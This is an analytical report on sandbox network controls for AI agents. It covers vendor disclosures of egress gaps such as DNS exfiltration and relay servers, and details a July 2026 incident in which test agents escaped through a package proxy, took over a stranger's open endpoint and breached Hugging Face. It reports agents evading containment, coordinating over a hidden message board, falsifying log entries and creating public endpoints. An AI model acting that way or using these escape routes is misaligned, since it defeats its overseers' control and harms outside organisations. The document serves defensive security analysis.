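Vendors let deployers decide whether to allow public access, partly because some services need it. Tensorlake lists webhook receivers, demonstrations, public APIs, browser applications and temporary previews. A webhook receiver accepts automatic notices from another company's system, which would not normally hold a Tensorlake key. CodeSandbox's *Host Privacy* describes an option that keeps a sandbox's code private but lets anyone open its previews, so that people can share prototypes. Replit, whose AI agent builds applications for customers, describes its division of duties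 in *Shared responsibility model* as an "intentional balance", in which customers are free to build anything and so must make certain decisions themselves. A vendor also cannot easily tell a deliberate public demonstration from a mistake, since both can have the same settings.

The argument for requiring authentication by default concerns deployers who never look at the setting. An open default works for the intended users, so these deployers get no sign that strangers can use the service too. With a closed default, a legitimate caller without a token gets an error, and the deployer finds out immediately. Many sandboxes also have no outside visitors. E2B points out that a deployer who uses the Code Interpreter only through its SDK has no other need for the public address, and the SDK sends the token automatically. Requiring a token therefore creates no extra work for that deployer.

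The case for closing direct connections to a sandbox by default is strong, because deployers can still publish what they choose. The main drawback is that this can break services that rely on open access. E2B avoided that by exempting older projects, so some of them remain open.

The choice is harder for web applications because visitors to a public website cannot be expected to hold a vendor's token, and the vendor cannot readily verify that the site has its own login. As a compromise, Modal lets a workspace manager block unauthenticated addresses, either everywhere or in one environment. Deploying a Web Function without Modal's token check then fails, even if the function has its own login, so a company may need a separate environment for public sites.

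### A demonstration that runs visitors' code

Suppose a company builds a web page where visitors enter short Python programs and see the results, using a Modal Web Function that runs each program in a sandbox. With the default access and network settings, anyone can call the function, and the programs can connect to any public address. A stranger could then attack other websites from the company's account, even though the sandbox accepts no incoming connections and its isolation is intact.

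| Choice | Unsafe to publish | Safer |
|---|---|---|
| Who can run code | Anyone | Users who have logged in |
| Where the code runs | In the Web Function itself, or in a sandbox that visitors share | In a new sandbox for each visitor |
| Egress | Open | Blocked |
| Credentials and private files | In the sandbox | Outside the sandbox |
| Time and number of runs | Unlimited | A short timeout and a limit per visitor |
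| Output | Shown as a web page on the company's main domain | Shown as plain text, or on a separate domain |

Modal's proxy token works well if the callers are the company's own programs, which can add it to each request. People who open the page in a browser don't send it, so the company needs a login in the application. If the demonstration has to be open to everyone, the other settings matter more. With egress blocked and nothing private in the sandbox, a stranger gets some computing time and the output of their own program. The company still pays for that time, so it needs the limits on use.

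Running the code in the Web Function itself is unsafe because Modal's functions, unlike its sandboxes, can use other resources in the customer's workspace by default. Sharing one sandbox among visitors is also unsafe. Cloudflare warns that all code in a sandbox can read the same files, even when it runs under different user accounts.

The company should set the egress block explicitly, wherever it hosts the demonstration. Cloudflare's *Sandbox security* lists internet access as off by default for its containers, but the August 2026 documentation for its Sandbox product lists it as on by default.

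The visitor's program controls the output, so if the application displays it as a web page on the company's main domain, scripts in the page can use another visitor's login cookies and call the company's services. Cloudflare recommends serving such pages from a domain that the main application does not use, so the browser never sends the login cookies to them.

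## What outside researchers found in vendors' network controls

In 2026, outside researchers found gaps in the network controls of AWS and Vercel by renting sandboxes as any customer would, switching on a restriction, and trying to get data past it. In most cases, data could leave even though the isolation held. The gaps fall into several classes, which call for different defences.

### A protocol nobody counted

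Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a group of AWS services for building and running agents. One of them, Code Interpreter, runs Python, JavaScript or shell commands for an agent inside a Firecracker microVM. It has three network modes. Public mode has no restrictions. Sandbox mode is meant to allow access only to Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service. VPC mode puts the interpreter in a private network that the customer configures, including which destinations and name lookups to allow.

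AWS originally advertised Sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access", according to the security company BeyondTrust (2026). Its researchers found that code in the interpreter could still look up public domain names, and that these lookups could carry data in both directions. In their own test account, they sent commands in and got sample customer records, keys and financial figures out while the sandbox continued to report that it had no network access.

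An attacker would first need to get code running in the interpreter. BeyondTrust suggests this could happen through instructions planted in a file the agent analyses, or through a compromised package among the more than 270 that come with the interpreter. The damage would depend on the interpreter's AWS role, the set of permissions its code acts under.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, confirmed the finding in *Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026). AWS changed its answer several times before it closed the route.

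| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the open lookups to AWS |
| 22 October 2025 | AWS reproduces a fuller demonstration and acknowledges its impact |
| 1 November 2025 | AWS deploys a fix |
| 17 November 2025 | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it has withdrawn the fix "due to other factors" |
| 23 December 2025 | AWS decides against a fix and plans to change the documentation instead |
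| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes the finding and its demonstration code |
| 7 April 2026 | Unit 42 publishes its own report |
| 15 April 2026 | AWS closes the route |

In a statement to BeyondTrust, AWS said its services were "operating as expected" and that Sandbox mode allowed DNS lookups so that S3 would work. But S3 needs lookups only for its own names, and Sandbox mode allowed others too. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* reports that since the April fix, only S3 names resolve. AWS had also given the problem a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, a high score for behaviour it describes as expected.

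AWS could argue more convincingly that any customer who needed complete isolation could have used VPC mode. But some customers had presumably chosen Sandbox mode because of its original description, and they had no particular reason to reread it. Unit 42 also points out that users cannot patch a managed environment themselves and have to rely on the controls AWS provides.

A deployer can guard against gaps in a sandbox's network block by listing every kind of traffic the sandbox can send, including the DNS lookups that come before a connection. If the work needs no network, the block should cover DNS too. If the work needs a few sites, the DNS resolver should answer only for those sites' names. Tuttle describes this arrangement at Vercel, where the firewall applies the same domain policy to lookups as to connections.

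### A permitted service shared with strangers

After AWS closed the lookups, Nigel Sood of Sonrai Security examined S3, the one destination that Sandbox mode still allowed. AWS had documented this access from the start. S3 holds many customers' files in separate stores called buckets, and Sandbox mode did not limit which buckets the code could use. Sood could read from and write to buckets that belonged to other organisations, even when the interpreter had no AWS role.

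An attacker with code running in the interpreter could send commands to that code and collect its files through their own S3 bucket. Removing the interpreter's IAM role would reduce what the code could steal from the customer's AWS account, but it would not protect a file that a user had given the agent to analyze.

Sonrai Security does not call this a vulnerability, since AWS designed the access to work this way. Sood adds that AWS cannot know which buckets each customer needs, and that restricting access now could break legitimate workflows. These are fair reasons not to change the default, but they do not rule out an optional list of buckets. Sood recommends VPC mode, with a policy on the connection to S3 that names the permitted buckets. In Sandbox mode, the access was still open when Sood wrote.

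Perimeter controls can address both the lookup and S3 routes out of AgentCore. A stricter filter closed the lookup route. A policy that distinguishes one bucket from another can close the S3 route, but a filter that checks only the name of the service can't. Some commentators drew a broader conclusion than this evidence supports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* quotes Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, as saying that perimeter controls are "architecturally insufficient" for agents that execute code.

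The Vercel Sandbox finding also involves a permitted server. When Vercel introduced domain lists for its firewall, its sample code listed two permitted destinations and noted that the sandbox could reach "nothing else". On 12 October 2026, the security startup AIR published research showing that data could reach other destinations. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes the weakness, which involves how servers handle digital certificates and can make an approved server pass data to an unapproved one. The sandbox never contacts the unapproved server, so only permitted traffic passes through the firewall. This puts at risk any file or key that code in the sandbox can read.

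AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman told Smalley that Vercel had asked for time because it did not yet know how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately comment, so this account of its response comes from AIR alone. Hoffman said the flaw appeared to be longstanding. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited it, but could not rule that out. As of 13 October, Vercel had no patch.

Hoffman called the leak "very hard" to patch. That is plausible, because the forbidden connection starts outside the sandbox, at a server Vercel may not control. Deployers can still reduce their exposure by closing the network before the agent touches private data, so the code has no permitted server to use as a relay. If the network has to stay open, a shorter allowlist leaves fewer possible relays.

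Before letting an agent reach any service, a deployer should check whether strangers can store data there and whether the service makes its own connections. Package services often make such connections, and OpenAI's agents used flaws in a package proxy to get out of their sandbox in July 2026.

### One policy, two readings

A filter can also fail when two components identify different sites as a request's destination, as in domain fronting, which Vercel's firewall does not prevent by default. Vercel now describes its domain filter more cautiously. In an earlier version of its firewall page, it offered "fine-grain access control" for services such as S3, down to the individual bucket, and for sites that share a server. By 16 September 2026, it had added that a domain allowlist limits the name a connection negotiates but does not determine which site behind that name responds.

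The earlier wording could have led a deployer who listed one bucket to assume that every other bucket was unreachable. That was true only if the storage service rejected requests whose server name and Host header did not match. The newer page is more useful because it describes what the deployer should check.

The safest design uses a single component to read the name, apply the policy, make the connection and refuse any request in which the names conflict. If a vendor's filter works differently, the deployer can use one of Vercel's two precautions, narrow hostnames or a rewritten Host header.

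Anthropic publishes a tool called sandbox-runtime, which restricts what programs can do on the machine where they run. A deployer who left the list of permitted domains empty would expect the tool to block all network requests. Because of a bug, sandboxed code could still make requests to the outside in that case, according to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*. An outside developer reported the bug, and Anthropic fixed it in version 0.0.16.

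This bug affected the deployers who had asked for the tightest setting. It would also have been easy to miss, because an agent with more access than intended completes its tasks without errors. Vercel treats an empty policy as a full block, but still recommends its explicit "deny-all" mode for that purpose, which leaves less to interpretation. The software should also fail closed, stopping the workload when a control is missing or can't be confirmed to be working.

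### Credentials within reach

The AgentCore findings were more serious because the interpreter's role could have broad permissions. AWS offers a starter toolkit that creates roles automatically when a developer sets up an agent. BeyondTrust found that the default role could read every S3 bucket in the customer's account and had full access to the DynamoDB database service and to every password and key in Secrets Manager. Other published examples of code interpreters used the same role.

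Unit 42 looked at the toolkit separately and called the result "Agent God Mode" because the roles apply across the whole account instead of only to the resources one agent needs. Its researchers also examined how an attacker could use such a role to compromise other agents in the account. An instruction planted in one customer's spreadsheet might then affect agents that never opened the file.

AWS's documentation for the toolkit presents automatic roles as a benefit under the heading "Instant Setup". They are convenient, and a role created before anyone knows which files an agent will use has to be broad or the agent will fail. That breadth becomes a problem when a developer carries the role over from a trial into a live product. BeyondTrust also pointed out that several AgentCore services can use the same role, so a developer may give the interpreter a role written for a component that needs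 access to secrets, even though the interpreter doesn't need that access.

AWS recommends a safer method, in which the customer checks the logs to see which permissions an agent has used, cuts the role down to those, and then sets an upper limit that holds even if someone later edits the role. With these limits, the open lookups would still have let data out, but the attacker could have reached far less of it.

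Unit 42 also found a problem in AgentCore Runtime, the service that hosts the agents. Its metadata service did not require session tokens, a safeguard AWS had introduced for its cloud machines in 2019. Hadad describes this as a "critical security regression" that could have let an attacker obtain credentials through ordinary web flaws. AWS has since fixed it. A safeguard in a vendor's older products is therefore weak evidence that its newer ones have it too, and a deployer should check that the metadata service is out of reach on each product it uses.

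### Flaws beneath the filter

In August 2026, Vercel announced a challenge with a $1 million prize pool, inviting attacks on both its isolation and its network controls. Under Vercel's rules, a researcher breached the network boundary by reaching an unauthorised destination, getting data out, or obtaining the keys that the firewall adds to requests. A single finding could earn up to $50,000.

The most serious result was a flaw that Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found in the host machine's Linux kernel, in the networking code that handles traffic from the sandboxes. Code inside a microVM could use the flaw to break isolation and read the host's memory. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that Yibelo demonstrated this on Vercel's live service. Yibelo also crashed a host and took control of one, but only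 on test machines set up to match Vercel's.

Vercel reported that nobody in the challenge had shown they could read a customer's files, secrets or application data, and that there was no sign of a real attack. The kernel's maintainers rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and have merged a fix. Yibelo writes in *PwnEscape* that Vercel moved quickly to protect its customers and warned other affected providers.

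Many vendors rely on the same kernel, so one flaw can undermine otherwise different products. Such a flaw can also weaken a defence against the credential problems at AgentCore. Vercel's firewall keeps keys out of the sandbox by adding them on the host, which protects them only while code in the sandbox cannot access the host's memory. The deployer cannot patch the host, but can ask the vendor when it applied the fix, and can limit what each key can do.

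In September, Cloudflare (2026) disclosed that researchers at the company Accomplish had found an isolation failure in Cloudflare's Containers product that could expose data earlier workloads had left on disk. Cloudflare has fixed the problem. No egress rule would have prevented the exposure, because the data crossed between customers inside Cloudflare's own systems.

### How far a disclosure can be trusted

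A disclosure is strong evidence that a named control failed on a particular date in the configuration the researchers tested. The AgentCore lookup finding is especially well supported because AWS reproduced the result and Unit 42 confirmed it. The Vercel filter finding is less well supported because the public account of both the flaw and Vercel's reply comes from AIR. Most of these researchers work for companies that sell security products and benefit from attention, which is a reason to discount a name like "Agent God Mode" but not a result that the vendor has reproduced.

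Disclosures cannot show how common such flaws are. Researchers often test well-known products or ones that offer a reward, and they seldom publish attempts that found nothing. They have reported several findings about Vercel partly because it paid people to look, and Yibelo judged Vercel's sandbox to be more hardened than the industry norm. A smaller vendor with no reported flaws may have a sound product or may never have been seriously tested.

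Researchers and vendors can also know about problems before the public does. Yibelo's team filed a separate report on escaping Vercel's network restrictions and left the details for a later post. BeyondTrust's finding stayed private for more than six months.

Vendors can also change a hosted service without the customer doing anything. A deployer who tested AgentCore's Sandbox mode in early November 2025, while AWS's first fix was in place, could have found the lookups blocked. AWS had withdrawn the fix by 17 November, and the same test would then have shown the lookups getting through.

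## The July 2026 intrusion and the open endpoint on Modal

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Along the way they took over a container belonging to a Modal customer, who had left an application open to the public. The main accounts by the companies involved are OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (27 July 2026), and a short statement by Modal.

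### A test with one permitted service

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the filters its products use to block hacking. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that did most of the damage. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, pointed out that the models had instructions to hack but not to leave the test.

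Each agent worked in a container without direct internet access. It could still install software through Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI ran on its own servers. The containers therefore didn't need to contact public package registries, but Artifactory could fetch material from the internet, which made it an indirect path out. Many agents shared one Artifactory login.

Agents had started trying to use this indirect path two months earlier. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had a spreadsheet task with links it could not open, and it tried to make Artifactory fetch them. The attempt failed, but by 26 May other agents had succeeded. They had also begun using Artifactory's storage as a message board, where they left notes for one another. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. OpenAI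 does not describe any fix before July.

### The alerts of 27 June and 5 July

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which ones respond. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and understood that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop.

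The monitoring had worked and the responders had the right explanation, but OpenAI had no rule that required a run to end once it crossed its network boundary. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recommends a rule that would end such runs "even if the behavior looks scientifically interesting".

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use made Artifactory unavailable, and monitoring raised another alert on 5 July. This time the responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The rebuilt version came online on 6 July. It had no shared login, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the types of request agents could make. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed that day. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Just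 after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached a public website through Artifactory again, using a different, previously unknown flaw.

OpenAI had fixed the flaw it knew of, but Artifactory still had wider access than the agents, so another flaw reopened the path. A safer design limits the package service's own egress and enforces that limit outside the service. The service could connect only to an allowlist of package registries, or it could have no internet connection and hold only packages that staff have copied in. An allowlist would still leave some risk, because strangers can publish packages on public registries, but it would have blocked connections to an unrelated application on Modal.

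On 9 July, an agent that had broken out of its container into the surrounding virtual machine tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, but the agent then reached the internet through Artifactory. The sandbox would have passed a test that checked only direct egress.

### The application on Modal

The agents could load web pages through Artifactory but could not submit forms or send data in the normal way, according to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside investigation based on public evidence. They worked around this by combining ordinary web services that act on the requests they receive. METR had warned of the same weakness in its own fetch-only proxy. A machine with a normal internet connection, where programs could keep running, was far more useful to the agents.

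On 9 July, the agents found an open endpoint in an application that a Modal customer had published under the label CyberGym, which is also the name of a cybersecurity benchmark. According to Dubach, Hugging Face later clarified that an unknown third party had deployed the application and that the original CyberGym software does not include the endpoint the agents used. The customer had therefore added the endpoint.

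According to Modal, the application had a public address, required no authentication, and was designed to compile and run code from anyone on the internet in a Modal Sandbox. OpenAI reports that the agents exploited the application to obtain a root shell, an interactive session with administrator rights inside the container. At first they could run only one command with each submission. By that evening, two agents had a lasting session and a way to pass other traffic through it.

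Root access inside a container gives control of that container's files and programs, but an isolation boundary still separates it from the host machine and other customers' workloads. Modal reports that this boundary held and that the agents affected no other customer's workloads. Some press coverage suggested a broader compromise. *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms* (Stanciuc, 2026) said the agent had compromised an account at Modal, and *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported access to a customer's account. The companies themselves say more narrowly that the agents took over an application the customer had published.

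OpenAI and Modal both say that the endpoint required no authentication, but OpenAI's list of events also includes agents sharing a "CyberGym API key" for the Modal application on 9 July. Neither company explains the key. It may have belonged to another function, or it may have been a key that anyone could find, in which case the application was still open in practice. If the owner had kept the key secret, the agents would have had to steal it, and the case would be weaker evidence about open endpoints. Both companies' statements that the endpoint required no authentication are evidence against this last possibility.

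In simplified form, the relay worked like this:

1. An agent in OpenAI's environment sent a request through Artifactory.
2. The request reached the application on Modal, which ran the agent's command in the customer's container.
3. The command contacted another company's service over the container's own internet connection.
4. The result came back through the container, or the command posted it on a public site where agents could read it.

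The agents used the container to query outside services with credentials they had found online, forward requests through temporary tunnels, and publish results on Hugging Face. Many agents benefited from access to this one container. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents built shared tools for reaching the internet through it. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

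### Inside Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset. With access to user accounts, agents could upload datasets, which Hugging Face's production machines, called workers, then processed. On 11 July a malicious dataset made a worker return its secrets, and later that day another dataset made a worker run the agents' commands. By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 workers, gained administrator-level access to a connected cluster, and downloaded four private code repositories.

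The intrusion crossed the boundary between strangers' data and the production systems that processed it. The workers held credentials, and some could obtain more from the metadata service. Processing uploads in sandboxes with no production credentials and no route to that service would have confined the damage. Hugging Face has since closed the two flaws and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

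At first, the Modal container had no direct network path into Hugging Face's cluster, so the agents passed commands and results through Hugging Face's public services. On 12 July they used a stolen key to enrol the container in the company's virtual private network (VPN), which gives approved machines access to internal systems. The container could then reach source code that Hugging Face kept off the public internet.

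Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. It reconstructed them mainly from logs that the agents had left in the Modal container, according to the summary quoted in Schneier's (2026) *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reproduces the company's daily counts, which include 7,677 actions on 11 July alone, an average of more than five a minute. Fortune (2026) reported that most actions failed. The total shows how many routes the agents could try, but it leaves out anything the logs did not capture.

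Hugging Face found that the agents had read five customer datasets, which seemed related to the benchmark, and some search records. It found no tampering with the models or software it publishes. Dubach warns that counting only the five datasets understates the intrusion, because the agents also reached an internal database, production clusters and service credentials. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations on its credential and key stores. The agents still read one stored secret that contained 136 keys, which suggests that storing the keys separately would have reduced the damage.

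### The alert of 19 July

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, with the help of language models that sort its security alerts, and cut off access on 13 July. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual use of the company's identity systems. The alert concerned a separate series of attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Agents had used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to escape from a container onto its host. They had also created load balancers (servers that receive traffic and pass it on) with public addresses in OpenAI's cloud, which could have exposed part of the internal research environment to the internet. An agent with enough permissions can therefore create new public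 endpoints, so a deployer's list of endpoints may be out of date within hours.

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face had also found OpenAI's Artifactory address during its investigation. The two companies realised they were looking at the same incident, and OpenAI announced it on 21 July.

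None of the three alerts came while the agents were attacking Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, treats the failure of real-time monitoring as one of the main findings. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made this assessment after it knew what to look for. The alert of 27 June is also a reason for caution, because earlier detection helps only if someone then stops the run.

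### What Modal's recommended controls would have stopped

After the incident, Modal recommended four measures for anything a customer exposes to the public internet. Each would have interrupted the attack at a different point.

| Recommended control | What it would have stopped | What could still have got through |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Agents submitting code to the application | An agent with a leaked key |
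| An allowlist of callers' IP addresses | Requests from OpenAI's network and other unlisted addresses | Requests through a permitted machine |
| Outbound access limited to what the application needs | Use of the container to contact Hugging Face, paste sites and temporary tunnels | Data sent to a permitted site, or returned in the application's own reply |
| Treating submitted code as untrusted | The lasting session, if each submission had run in a new sandbox with a short time limit | Single commands, while the network stayed open |

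Authentication would probably have kept the agents out of this application as long as its keys stayed secret, but the agents were good at finding leaked credentials. Besides the 14 Hugging Face tokens, they found a login for an outside storage service in a public archive of pasted text and used that account to store files for the attack. An address allowlist would have given some protection against a leaked key.

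If the customer wanted the application open to anyone, the egress limit mattered most. With all outbound traffic blocked, the agents could still have run their code and read the output, but the container could not have contacted Hugging Face or joined its VPN. If the application needed benchmark files from Hugging Face, the customer could have copied them in beforehand, since allowlisting Hugging Face would have let the container reach the eventual victim.

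The block would also have had to cover DNS, which the agents used to carry data out during the attack, according to Swarm traces.

Closing the application might not have protected Hugging Face. On 12 July an agent used the Modal container to download a large private benchmark file from Hugging Face, and that evening an agent downloaded the same file through Artifactory. Agents were also reaching Hugging Face through chains of other web services. In May, agents in an unrelated research run had built relays on Hugging Face's own hosting service. Losing the Modal container would have slowed the agents, since it was the base for much of the attack, but the earliest reliable place to stop them was OpenAI's network.

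### Whether the sandbox worked

Modal's statement that its platform "and isolation were not compromised in any way" invites a further conclusion, that the sandbox worked. Modal does not draw it in those words. Set out in full, the argument would run as follows:

1. A vendor's sandbox works if it keeps the code inside away from the host machine and from other customers.
2. The agents' code stayed inside one customer's container.
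3. Therefore the sandbox worked.

The evidence that the code stayed inside the container is good but not independent. Modal has an interest in saying it did, and OpenAI's report relies partly on Modal's confirmation. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the extent of the security compromise. Still, none of the published accounts describes an effect on another Modal customer, and the attack did not require one, because the agents needed an internet connection and a place to run programs, and the container already gave them both.

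The definition of "works" is weak because it covers isolation but not containment. The boundary around the container apparently held, as other Modal customers needed, but nothing prevented the container from sending attacks over the internet to Hugging Face.

A defender of the argument can reply that the customer chose the settings. Modal offers authentication and egress controls, but it cannot know which outgoing connections a customer's program needs, and blocking all unusual traffic would break legitimate work. On this view, the sandbox worked as the customer configured it, and that configuration did not include containment.

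This reply partly answers the question of blame, but a customer who never looked at Modal's egress settings would have had an open network by default. The reply also doesn't change the outcome for Hugging Face. A deployer should read "the platform was not compromised" as referring to the host and the other customers, and should ask separately what its own sandbox could do to outsiders.

### Who was responsible

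OpenAI, Modal, Modal's unnamed customer and Hugging Face each controlled part of the chain. Published accounts have tended to shift attention from Modal to its customer. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Hugging Face originally wrote that the agents had abused an external sandbox "hosted on a third-party provider's infrastructure", as quoted by Willison (2026). The later version in Schneier's post attributes the hosting to "a user of a third-party infrastructure provider".

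In a client alert, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler accepts that the exposure came from the customer's configuration. It concludes that an organisation can run its own agents carefully and still be harmed through an endpoint that somebody else left open, so it regards agent risk as a matter of vendors, contracts and supply chains as well as internal controls. The firm advises companies to ask sandbox vendors whether their contracts require notice when an incident elsewhere on a shared platform reaches the customer, and to confirm that their own teams have not left unauthenticated endpoints or sandboxes on outside infrastructure.

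In light of the incident, the firm also asks which external systems an organisation's agents can reach and whether the organisation could detect an agent leaving its sandbox. It suggests rehearsing an incident in which the organisation does not yet know that its own system is the source. OpenAI was in that position on 17 July, when it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. However, the alert understates one danger by describing an escaped agent as able to reach any system where it can authenticate. By the firm's own account, the application on Modal required no authentication.

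Dubach assigns responsibility according to what each party controls. The organisation running an evaluation is responsible for its goal, model, tools and starting environment; infrastructure providers for their dependencies and isolation; and the affected company for its own detection and response. Each should keep logs that let the others reconstruct events. The division is sensible, but it has no separate category for the customer who published the application. That customer neither ran the evaluation nor provided the platform, and was itself one of the agents' victims.

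Public officials have focused on OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that considers the company's safeguards and oversight inadequate. In the multi-state letter to OpenAI, on the Iowa Attorney General's letterhead (2026), the states complain that the test environment failed to contain the agent. Alabama issued a subpoena in August over what the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". Schneier, a security expert, asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the federal law against computer intrusion, and compared the case to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that got loose.

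California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). In a technical report published before the suit, OpenAI attributed the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" but conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

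On the published evidence, an escape through Artifactory was foreseeable by 27 June at the latest, when responders knew that agents were using the service to move through the network. The choice of Hugging Face as a target was harder to predict, although agents had used exposed Hugging Face tokens to create repositories there in May. OpenAI does not say whether anyone noticed at the time.

OpenAI therefore bears the most responsibility. It started the agents, removed some of their safeguards, and had two clear chances to keep them stopped before 8 July. The Modal customer's mistake made the attack easier, and Modal's open egress default made that mistake more serious. Hugging Face was the victim, but its design let uploaded data reach production credentials. These are judgements about who could have prevented what, and a court may divide legal liability differently.

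### How much one case can establish

The incident proves that agents can turn a permitted package service into a way out, and that they can use a stranger's open sandbox against other companies while its isolation holds. The evidence for both is strong because OpenAI, Modal and Hugging Face have different interests and still agree on the main sequence of events. *Swarm traces*, a paper by outside researchers, adds support. It decodes more than 80,000 of the agents' payloads from public links, and Hugging Face confirmed that they matched its own findings.

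Dubach points out that a single case can't show how often this happens, and that the conditions were unusual because the models were highly capable and had reduced safeguards. OpenAI also launched tens of thousands of agents at once, gave some of them enough computing power to work for days, and set many of them tasks that may have been impossible. An ordinary coding agent in a vendor sandbox works under different conditions. The case also doesn't show how many other open applications there are on Modal.

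The record also has gaps. Hugging Face did not know about the particular set of links in *Swarm traces* until September. Wijk and colleagues worked with transcripts that were missing small parts, and agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of them. They also relied heavily on AI models to read the material. The accounts still disagree on details such as the timing of root access on the outside sandbox. According to Dubach, the first root-level command Hugging Face recovered there dates from 04:01 UTC on 9 July, while OpenAI first confirms root access at 11:34. Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents.

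These gaps leave room for dispute about the agents' motives. OpenAI and Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted the benchmark's solutions, while Wijk and colleagues found that they mainly wanted to learn how its scoring worked. Whatever the motive, the important facts for a deployer are that Artifactory had wider access than the agents did and that the application on Modal ran strangers' code with an open network connection.

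### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI required every workload in the affected research environment to run in a microVM and at first denied all outbound network access. It blocked Artifactory there and later removed it completely. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

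On 19 July, agents escaped from a container to its host through a flaw in the kernel that the two shared. A microVM guards against that kind of escape, but it would not have closed the route through Artifactory.

To address that problem, OpenAI is adding two independent layers of network control for high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and one across the surrounding cluster. If an agent gets past the first, the second should still block the connection. The second layer helps with indirect paths only if it also restricts the supporting services, because in July the forbidden traffic left from Artifactory, not the agent's container. OpenAI's plan bars high-risk workloads from "direct or transitive Internet access" and calls for isolating, restricting or replacing the services they can still reach. Separate controls should prevent a workload or a compromised service from changing its own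 network limits.

Removing Artifactory closes one indirect path, but agents still need some outside material. High-risk workloads may use a cached internet-access service when a task requires it, and other research workloads may get live access case by case. Before the incident, OpenAI had such a service, WebCache, with centrally enforced controls. In May, agents used it to write to Hugging Face and set up relays there. The replacement therefore needs the same scrutiny as Artifactory: what it can contact, whether it can send data as well as fetch it, and what happens if an agent takes it over.

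OpenAI has also changed the rule that failed on 27 June. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is working on a mechanism to end an evaluation automatically when nobody responds, which would make this part of the system fail closed.

The evidence for these changes comes from OpenAI, which said in August that several were still under way. Wijk and colleagues did not assess them. OpenAI plans to test the changes by having its own models regularly attack the research environment, including its supporting services.

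## Incidents in test environments supplied by outside firms

After OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models reached the open internet during tests and entered the systems of three organisations. OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar cases within a week, and in September Anthropic reported a fourth case of its own.

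Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks before release, supplied the environment in every case. Much like a deployer who rents a sandbox, the laboratories ran agents behind network controls that another firm had set up.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information, the flag. As in OpenAI's own July test, the models ran with reduced safeguards. In the Anthropic and OpenAI cases, the instructions wrongly stated that the model had no internet access. Meta's brief public statement does not describe its model's instructions.

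### The six cases

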